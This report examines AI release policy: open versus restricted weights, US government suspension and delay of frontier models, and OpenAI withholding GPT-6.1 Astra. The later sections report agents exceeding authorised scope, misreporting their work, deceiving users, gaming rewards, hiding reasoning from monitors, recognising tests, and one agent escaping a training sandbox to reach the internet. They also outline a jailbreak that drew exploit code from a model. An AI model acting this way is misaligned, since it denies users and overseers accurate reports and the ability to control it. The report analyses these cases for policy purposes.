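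The shares depend heavily on the ranges. Controlled access is the best option in 7.7 percent of settings in the narrow ranges and 32.3 percent in the wide ones, where its share almost equals that of safeguarded open weights. Within the main ranges, its share rises from 2.5 percent in the quarter of settings with the least opportunistic misuse to 38.2 percent in the quarter with the most. Its share falls from 25.3 to 12.9 percent as sophisticated attackers get faster at finding substitutes, and from 31.5 to 6.5 percent as the benefits of wider access grow. The speed of attackers, the paper's central idea, therefore affects the ranking less than some other inputs do.

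Safeguarded open weights do better when many independent defenders add protection that a few could not, and their share rises from 26.8 to 60.4 percent as this effect gets stronger. In a separate test at the baseline, Commey allowed for the time people need to put published weights to use. Immediate release with safeguards then beat a defender-first window only if defenders did so before sophisticated attackers did.

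These shares are fractions of the settings Commey tested, not probabilities. The simulation gives every setting equal weight, although no data show that the settings are equally likely. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6 percent of settings, but that does not mean a laboratory has a 43.6 percent chance of being right to publish. If the true level of misuse is in the highest quarter of the range, for example, the overall figures are a poor guide. Also, 118 of the window's 642 wins were by less than 0.01, compared with a median margin of 0.227 across all settings. Commey kept the discount rate and defensive reach fixed, so the simulation understates the uncertainty.

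### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Commey's rates formalise an older question about scientific publication. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing AI research prevents more misuse than it causes. Publication helps attackers only if they can apply the knowledge and could not have obtained it anyway. The attackers who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", able to use the work but not to produce it themselves.

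Who is in that zone depends on what a developer publishes. Two master's students at Brown University trained and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding the weights was futile. But the weights would have been far more useful to people who could run a model but could not afford to train one.

Defenders benefit from publication if a good defence exists and people can adopt it easily. Software flaws often meet both conditions, since a developer can write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. In other fields, knowing how an attack works may not help defenders much. For example, a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, but the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system.

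Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse would often be hard to fix because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already obtained money from a company by imitating a chief executive's voice over the phone. People identify each other by voice, and no software update can change that. A company could install a detector for imitated voices, but it might have to monitor calls and tolerate false alarms. Large technology firms often have to build the defences, and they are also the defenders most likely to make the relevant discovery even if nobody publishes it.

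They tentatively concluded that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than it does for software flaws. They considered only security, not the wider benefits of open science, and their examples date from the period of GPT-2. An AI that finds software flaws is closer to the case where they thought publication helps security, because its findings lead to patches. But patches have since become a weaker defence. According to *The Oracle's Gambit*, attackers can now turn a published patch into a working attack within hours, instead of the days or weeks they used to need.

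Shevlane and Dafoe disagree with Commey about competitors. Commey counts a competitor's release as one way attackers get a substitute. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ignore the argument that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise two laboratories could each justify publishing by pointing to the other, even though attackers would have nothing if both held back.

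Both approaches are useful, but for different decisions. If a competitor has already published equivalent weights, a laboratory has to take them into account to predict what its own restriction will achieve. If nobody has published yet, the laboratory may influence what others do, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-2. Treating a competitor's release as inevitable could then help bring it about.

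### When profit leads to too much restriction, or too little

A developer may prefer a different policy from the one that is best for society. Commey represents the developer's aim as profit minus the share of the harm from attacks that the developer has to bear. Harm to other people affects the decision only through this share, and benefits to other people count only if they bring the developer money.

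A developer can therefore restrict an AI too much. If it hosts the AI instead of releasing the weights, it earns subscriptions, collects usage data and makes customers dependent on it, whether or not the restriction delays any attacker. It also loses nothing by excluding volunteers who cannot pay, even though they might have used the weights to repair software that millions of people rely on.

Restriction can be profitable even when there is no security risk. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed a developer whose customer builds an application and may later switch to a rival's AI. Publishing technical information makes the developer's AI easier to adapt, but some of that information also helps the customer adopt the rival's. Under some conditions, the developer earns most by charging a high fee and publishing less so that the customer stays.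 Requiring full openness can backfire, because a developer that no longer expects to keep the customer may raise its fee.

Some evidence suggests that companies protect a technical lead. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, compared language models by their scores on a 100-point benchmark. For every 10 points by which a model beat the best existing open model, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open it. This could be because companies are protecting their profits or because they are being cautious, since stronger models may be more dangerous.

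The pursuit of profit can also lead companies to restrict their AI too little. A company may publish weights to undercut a competitor's paid product, set a technical standard or attract developers to its other services. If criminals then misuse the AI, most of the harm falls on their victims rather than the company. Habibi found that large technology companies were more likely than other for-profit developers to open their models, other things being equal. One explanation is that they have many products that could become more profitable if outsiders improved the models.

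A developer that gives defenders early access may end it too soon for the same reason. The developer bears the cost of postponing sales, while the defenders and their users get much of the protection. *The Oracle's Gambit* notes that the early-access window a developer chooses can therefore be shorter than is best for society.

Regulators could try to correct these incentives, but they would need to know the risks. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* finds that gradual adoption is best when society can learn about the dangers over time, and that the market gets adoption wrong when firms do not bear all the damage. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that taxes on harm cannot fully solve the problem, partly because a regulator cannot observe what a developer expects. They propose that the regulator choose between immediate release and a controlled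 trial. After a trial, the regulator would approve or withdraw the system based on the results. For open weights, the trial would have to come before publication.

### What nobody has measured

Commey lists six things that a developer would need to know and that remain unmeasured:

- how long sophisticated attackers need to get an adequate substitute by any route
- how long different defenders need to get a substitute they may legally use, and what it costs them
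- how long defenders take to turn access into tested and installed protection
- how many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do
- how much protection wider participation adds, and whether a capability is cheaper to use for attack or defence
- how often a provider's safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how quickly defenders can get an exception, and whether they can keep sensitive evidence on their own systems.

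The closest evidence on substitutes comes from the AI Security Institute, which, according to Commey, reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. But an attacker might steal a model sooner, and a defender might need much longer to start using a published one. The developer of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, which few small organisations have.

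Evidence on blocked defensive work is just as limited. Commercial models refused to help Hugging Face investigate its July breach because the records contained real attack commands. This incident shows that safeguards can obstruct defenders, but not how often they do.

Commey's model would still have some gaps even if all six quantities were measured. It treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, although a real one might be good at finding flaws but bad at exploiting them. It also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, whereas a single leak could give both groups the same weights at once.

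Developers could start by recording how long protection takes to reach users, and Commey suggests including such estimates in a release memorandum. Gold Eagle might also provide a public record of these times. The White House announced this clearinghouse in July 2026 to pass AI-assisted reports of software flaws to government and critical infrastructure. It said the clearinghouse had begun receiving and prioritising reports, but gave no figures for how long repairs took.

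## Releases restricted at the request of the US government

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, called for a clearinghouse like Gold Eagle and invited AI developers to show the government their most capable models early. Before officials had worked out a procedure for this early access, the government intervened in two releases. On 12 June it issued a legal order that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after releasing them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers at the White House's request.

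### What Executive Order 14409 provides for

The order's provisions on releasing models, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concern hacking ability. Officials develop classified tests and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, makes that determination. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners get early access, so the public release may come later still.

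Participation is voluntary. These provisions do not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance for new models, but they do not stop officials from restricting a model under another law. The order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, and it does not specify what happens if 30 days pass without an answer.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if the review was too short. Agencies had until 1 August to work out the details.

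### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He wrote that "until further notice" the company needed a licence before sending either model abroad or giving any foreign person access to it (News Times, 2026). This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

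Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites an expert who said the Commerce Department had never before used this power over emerging technologies. Other experts doubted that the power applied, because customers use a hosted model remotely and the export regulations do not control remote access.

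Officials gave several reasons. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might obtain the models. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the government also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China.

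These reasons are compatible, but they call for different remedies. Anthropic could respond to a jailbreak with better safeguards and remove an unsuitable partner, but it could do little about weak government networks except wait. Outsiders who did not know which concern was decisive could not tell when the suspension should end.

It is also unclear whether the government first tried a voluntary approach. The official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release. Both accounts could be true if the request came after the jailbreak report. Four members of Congress asked Lutnick about the order of events on 18 June, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

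### What Anthropic disputed

Anthropic complied, and agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the evidence and the procedure. Anthropic said officials had described only a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one kind of behaviour, and had done so only verbally. No tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, which would unlock a wide range of behaviours. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers could hardly release new ones.

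The jailbreak report came from researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit.

If those results are right, the reported jailbreak added almost no risk. The results are Anthropic's own, although more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts publicly supported its position. The government might still have feared that attackers would soon find something worse, and Anthropic had conceded that someone would probably discover a universal jailbreak eventually. But that concern applies to every hosted model with dangerous abilities, and Anthropic could have responded to a serious jailbreak by tightening its safeguards or closing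 access. On the public evidence, withdrawing Fable 5 from everyone does not seem justified.

### How the suspension ended

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions listed in an annex to his letter. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day after a 19-day absence.

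By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, it is harder to see why the old safeguards had required a suspension. A published CAISI assessment might have explained this, but *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that the administration had reportedly told CAISI in June to stop issuing public reports on models.

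### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the request was made because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Because Lutnick wanted all the relevant agencies to have tested and approved the model, he also spoke to OpenAI's Sam Altman on 24 June.

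The preview began on 26 June with 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). Accounts differ on who approved them. Altman told staff that the government was "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI told the public only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. When OpenAI announced the general release, a White House official denied having approved it: "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)). That denial concerned the general release, so it does not directly contradict Altman's account of the preview.

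OpenAI might have delayed general release anyway. Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI* reports that OpenAI had shared a plan for a staggered release before Lutnick's call. OpenAI also wrote that it chose a phased release partly because tests could not capture every way people might use GPT-5.6, though it judged the model to be below the Critical level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework.

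OpenAI carried out the arrangement but objected to it. The company wrote that such a process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, defenders of computer systems and foreign partners. It called the preview a short-term step towards wider availability.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. In the meantime, CAISI tested the model further and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe any (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the delay made GPT-5.6 safer. The delay was less disruptive than the suspension of Fable 5 because the public had not yet started to rely on GPT-5.6.

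### Requests, pressure and legal orders

| Government action | Legal force | What refusing meant |
|---|---|---|
| Asking Anthropic to pause its release, by one official's account | None | A binding order followed |
| Lutnick's letter to Anthropic | Binding | Criminal and civil penalties |
| Asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | None | No penalty announced |
| Inviting developers to share models under Order 14409 | None | No penalty in the order |

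OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's newest products. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* said that cooperation did not seem "all that voluntary". In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, made the threat more explicit. He told a House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the order's voluntary path (S&P Global (2026)).

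A request backed by that threat is pressure, even if the official making it never mentions a penalty, so OpenAI's compliance is little evidence of how cautious the company would have been on its own. Such a request also lets both sides avoid responsibility for a delay. The company can attribute the decision to the government, and the government can answer, as the White House official did, that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

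### The case for government involvement

The government may know things a developer cannot. Its intelligence agencies study which hostile groups want better hacking tools and how soon they might get them, which is one of the quantities Commey listed as unmeasured. It also knows how vulnerable its own networks are. If officials had evidence that a few more weeks would let them repair an important system, that could justify a delay even though Anthropic's tests gave no reason for one.

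The government can also restrict several developers' models and prosecute people who misuse them, whereas a developer can restrict only its own model. De Mooy, a critic of the secrecy, accepted that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable in principle, since governments have reviewed other dual-use technologies for decades.

A common rule would also protect a cautious developer from losing customers to a less careful one. Bostrom and colleagues' argument for shared decisions supports such a rule too. But the government treated developers differently in June. It gave Anthropic a binding order and made a request to OpenAI, while GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though it could find the same flaws when Anthropic tested it. Anthropic afterwards called for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

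### A framework that few people have read

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it refused to publish the framework even though only the tests and the threshold for covered models are classified. An official said that the other parts being unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

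Most public information about the framework comes from people who attended briefings. They told Axios (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer would limit its employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs. The framework excludes open models, whose releases are the hardest to reverse, but Mitchell (*SCOOP*, 2026) reported that the administration was considering extending it to them.

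Companies that missed the White House meeting on 4 August did not know what the framework contained. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry still did not know the thresholds or the trusted partners. In September, a coalition from the left and right called for the framework to be published. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large firms that have read the rules. A large developer can plan its launch around the review, while a smaller one may not learn that its model qualifies for review until it is ready to release it.

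The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and seems to have remained so in early December. On 3 December, officials and six companies instead set dates under a separate voluntary accord on internal controls. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Those audits may improve safety inside the companies, but developers will not learn from them when the government will ask for a model to be delayed. Congress may press for more, since Democrats won both chambers in November and incoming committee chairs promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

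### Favouritism and lost access

When officials choose a model's first customers, they can give some companies an advantage over others. De Mooy noted that about 100 organisations had access under arrangements with no published criteria. A hospital left off the list could not find out how to qualify. Because Lutnick could remove an organisation at any time, those on the list had a reason to avoid criticising him.

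Gizmodo suspected that the action against Anthropic had little to do with safety, since the company was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. That dispute gave some officials a plausible motive to retaliate. But the government soon asked OpenAI to restrict a similarly capable model, which suggests that it was also worried about the capability. It may have treated Anthropic more harshly because Fable 5 was already public. The evidence doesn't establish the motive, and the suspension could have been unjustified even if every official was sincere.

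The restrictions also affected people who had no part in the dispute. Defenders lost a tool, and European officials complained about depending on decisions made in Washington. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that the US would depart from its strategy of encouraging innovation "at our peril".

### What outsiders would need to see

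To judge such a delay, an outsider would first need to know what the model did, how serious it was, and whether other models could do the same. The government could publish this without the prompts that produced the behavior. Anthropic and several partners have drafted a scale that could help. It scores jailbreaks on how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. But a company should not be the only one to score failures of its own safeguards, so CAISI or another outside body would have to check the result.

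The outsider would also need to know the standard that the finding failed to meet. No close equivalent seems to have fully published rules, but export controls on encryption and computer hardware come nearest. According to De Mooy, the government has long published technical thresholds for these products, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A manufacturer can compare its product with the threshold before trying to sell it abroad. These rules govern exports rather than domestic releases, but they show that the government can publish a threshold while keeping its tests secret.

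An AI threshold is harder to write. Some laws and bills base it on the amount of computation used in training, such as 10^26 operations, because a developer can calculate that in advance. But later training can make a model much better at hacking without adding much computation. De Mooy therefore proposed using a published number only to decide which models need a closer look, then testing what those models can do.

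The 2018 export law also requires an interagency review and public notice before the government identifies an emerging technology to control. The four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had completed both steps. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review of the Anthropic letter and said none was necessary. He said the bureau had evaluated the risks and that CAISI handled such assessments, without identifying the standard the models had failed.

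Without a fixed deadline, a temporary review can become indefinite withholding. De Mooy would let the developer release the model when the deadline passes, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. Officials who discover a serious danger on the last day could still act, but they could not delay a release by failing to decide.

Finally, a developer needs a way to challenge the decision. De Mooy proposed written reasons, with only narrow omissions for national security, and an appeal to a different authority. Anthropic instead spent more than two weeks negotiating with the department that had imposed the restriction. De Mooy also wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. These figures would not help an attacker, but they could show whether some developers routinely wait longer than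 others.

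## GPT-6.1 Astra and models kept for internal use

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to offer the public in October. The model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised, and it did not always report its work accurately. OpenAI apparently made this decision on its own initiative, whereas it had limited GPT-5.6 in June because officials asked it to.

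A developer can keep using a model that it never releases. The model can still do research, act on other people's computers and give its owner an advantage, while outsiders learn much less about it than about a commercial product.

### The failings OpenAI named

OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 Astra as an agent that would carry out long tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser. It would have followed GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reported that the new model wrote better, handled complex jobs alone and was less prone to "model laziness", or giving up when a task became hard.

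CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work to users. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that in tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe. It also gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had and had not done. Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model behaved deceptively more often than GPT-6 Astra.

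"Deceptive" here describes the model's reports without specifying their cause. If an agent checks half the files and reports that it checked them all, it misleads the user whatever the cause. The two failings also make each other worse, because a user given a false report may never discover that the agent exceeded its instructions.

### Persistence and permission

Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and making it persistent. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a customer database, and the agent's password does not work. An agent that gives up easily will stop, while a more persistent one may find a colleague's password in another file and use it without permission to finish the task. Training that rewards finished tasks can therefore also reward agents for exceeding their authorised scope.

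This trade-off is probably not fixed. Suppose an agent has 200 difficult tasks, of which it could finish 100 by permitted means and would need new permission for the other 100. If it always stops at an obstacle, it abandons the first 100 unnecessarily, and if it never stops, it oversteps on the other 100. Changing how persistent the agent is reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Both would fall if the agent got better at recognising when it needs permission, which OpenAI seems not to have achieved by September.

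### Whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model

GPT-6.1 Astra could have harmed customers who used it honestly, whereas with GPT-2 and Mythos Preview the developers mainly feared misuse. Vetting customers, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, would have done little to prevent that harm. Whether substitutes exist also matters less here, because a customer who stays with GPT-6 Astra avoids the new model's faults whatever else is available.

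Customers lost fairly little, since they could still use GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI might have learned something from a small trial with customers who knew about the faults and gave the agent no access to sensitive accounts. But based on what the company disclosed, withholding the model seems justified.

OpenAI's motives may have been mixed. Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after its agents exceeded their instructions, and that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. OpenAI therefore had reason to appear careful. It also reduced the commercial cost by releasing a cheaper model on 29 September, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as having "near-Astra intelligence". Even so, it gave up an upgrade to its leading product on the eve of its annual developer conference,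 while competing with Anthropic for the same business customers.

### Which test results OpenAI published

OpenAI does not seem to have published any scores for GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain described the failings in general terms, but the public did not learn how many tests the model took, how often it failed or what result would have been good enough.

OpenAI published far more about GPT-6 Astra, which it had released. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has more than 20 pages on alignment, covering whether the model obeys warnings, exploits a trap that testers have planted, or deceives users when its search tool is broken. It also includes outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, so GPT-6.1 Astra regressed in an area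 where the company had recently reported an improvement.

Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model, so they may never publish one for a model that fails so badly they withhold it. The public would then have the least information about the models that performed worst.

### What happened to GPT-6.1 Astra afterwards

Beaumont called the decision a delay, but OpenAI gave no new date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. The company hoped to reuse the base model, the version before the final rounds of training, in later GPT-6 models.

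OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. It did not report whether GPT-6.2 Astra came from the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra.

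OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol left obstacles out of their reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI said it was investigating the cause. The new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests.

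OpenAI therefore withheld one model partly for inaccurate reporting, then released another that was less accurate than GPT-6 Astra in at least one respect. These decisions could be consistent if GPT-6.1 Astra made more serious false claims, or if its overstepping was the deciding reason to withhold it. But without scores for the withheld model, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI improved the model or relaxed its standard.

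In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi doubted that the equal scores were reassuring. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, its scores will overstate its safety, and they will overstate it more if the model recognises tests more often.

### How outside experts reacted

The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected comments the day after the announcement. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to halt the rollout. He found it odd that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

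Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, called it "great news" that companies would stop a release after poor safety tests. But he wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how companies make these decisions, so that the decisions do not depend on a voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may leave the underlying problem in place, so OpenAI would need to show improvement in situations beyond those tests.

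Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield welcomed the decision as a small step and called for government-led regulation. Newman-Griffis was sceptical of promises to slow down, saying that the more companies talk about it, "the less change we see".

These experts had no access to the model, so they were endorsing the principle of withholding a system that fails its developer's tests, not confirming OpenAI's results. Baronchelli's comparison with a car is also imperfect, because a car withheld from sale usually stays off public roads, while an AI agent can reach other people's computers even if its developer doesn't sell it.

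### What an unreleased model can still do

According to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe both inside the company and in customers' hands, but had "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. This suggests a lower standard for internal use, which can be reasonable because employees know the model's faults and can watch it closely. But an internal agent may have access to things no customer has, such as the company's research code and the weights of other models.

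Research is one of the main uses of internal models. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Models also help build their successors. OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as its first "externally released" model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement in its Preparedness Framework, which leaves open whether an internal model reached that level earlier.

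The faults that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra are particularly serious in research. The GPT-6.2 system card, as quoted by thezvi, describes how a model could alter the code or results of tests, produce unsuitable training data, or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments. Each contribution might look like ordinary work. If reviewers missed the problem, it could weaken the safety measures for later models, including models the public eventually uses, so keeping a model with these faults inside the company does not contain the harm.

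Unreleased models have also acted on outside systems. A model OpenAI was using only internally drove the intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to train without internet access found a gap in the restrictions and queried a public chatbot. According to Mint, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the training run. OpenAI said the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra. The company then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had added precautions.

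That pause limited dangers that withholding a product does not, because it also stopped the company's own use. Neither CBS News nor Bloomberg reported whether employees went on using GPT-6.1 Astra after OpenAI cancelled its release. Before OpenAI expanded internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex, its programming tool, it tested the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors models and can stop them.

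The owner of an unreleased model also gains an advantage that competitors cannot buy. Anthropic's staff, for example, used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. If an internal model lets one laboratory do 18 months of research in a year while its rivals do 12 with public tools, the laboratory gains six months on them each year. The gap grows faster if each new model speeds up the work again. Customers and competitors may not notice the gap until the laboratory's next product appears.

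### Staff doubts about releasing these models at all

On 24 November Mills reported for Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. The companies were debating whether to keep their most advanced models for internal use instead of releasing them. Some people wanted to stop training new models altogether, while others thought the problems could be solved.

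The account rests on more than two dozen unnamed sources, some of them outside the two companies. They gave technical reasons for their doubts. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. One researcher expected models smarter than their makers to "be able to trick us successfully".

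Readers cannot check how many employees share these doubts or what results they have seen. Worried employees are probably more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But some published evidence fits the account. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, and Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. This evidence supports the claim that monitoring is getting harder, but it does not show that the companies have models they can never release.

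In response, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson addressed the proposal to keep models internal more directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security, and said it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

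Anthropic's reply is right about the risk, and it implies that a company should restrict its own use of a model it considers too dangerous for customers. But neither reply specified a test result that would lead the company to stop using a model. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first. An internal-only policy would not remove that temptation, because a company could still sell what the model produces, such as scientific discoveries or finished software.

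### Which legal duties reach internal use

Most duties to inform the public about a particular model begin when a developer offers it to others. California and New York also regulate some risks from internal use, while the European Union's AI Act mainly covers models that reach the EU market.

| Rules | Duties that reach internal use | Duties that begin at release |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety framework that covers internal use; summaries of internal risk assessments for the state; reports of critical safety incidents | Public report on the model |
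| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework that covers internal use; incident reports within 72 hours | Public report on the model |
| EU AI Act | Few, if the use is purely internal | Technical documentation; assessing and reducing systemic risks |
| EU Code of Practice, which developers join voluntarily | Risk assessments during development of models meant for the market | Full report on the model to the EU's AI Office |

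SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Their published frameworks must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also review their safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

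Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The developer must publish a report on an individual model later, when it deploys the model, which SB 53 defines as making it available to a third party. Giving outsiders access mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. OpenAI therefore did not have to publish that report for GPT-6.1 Astra, although its internal use of the model could still fall under its framework.

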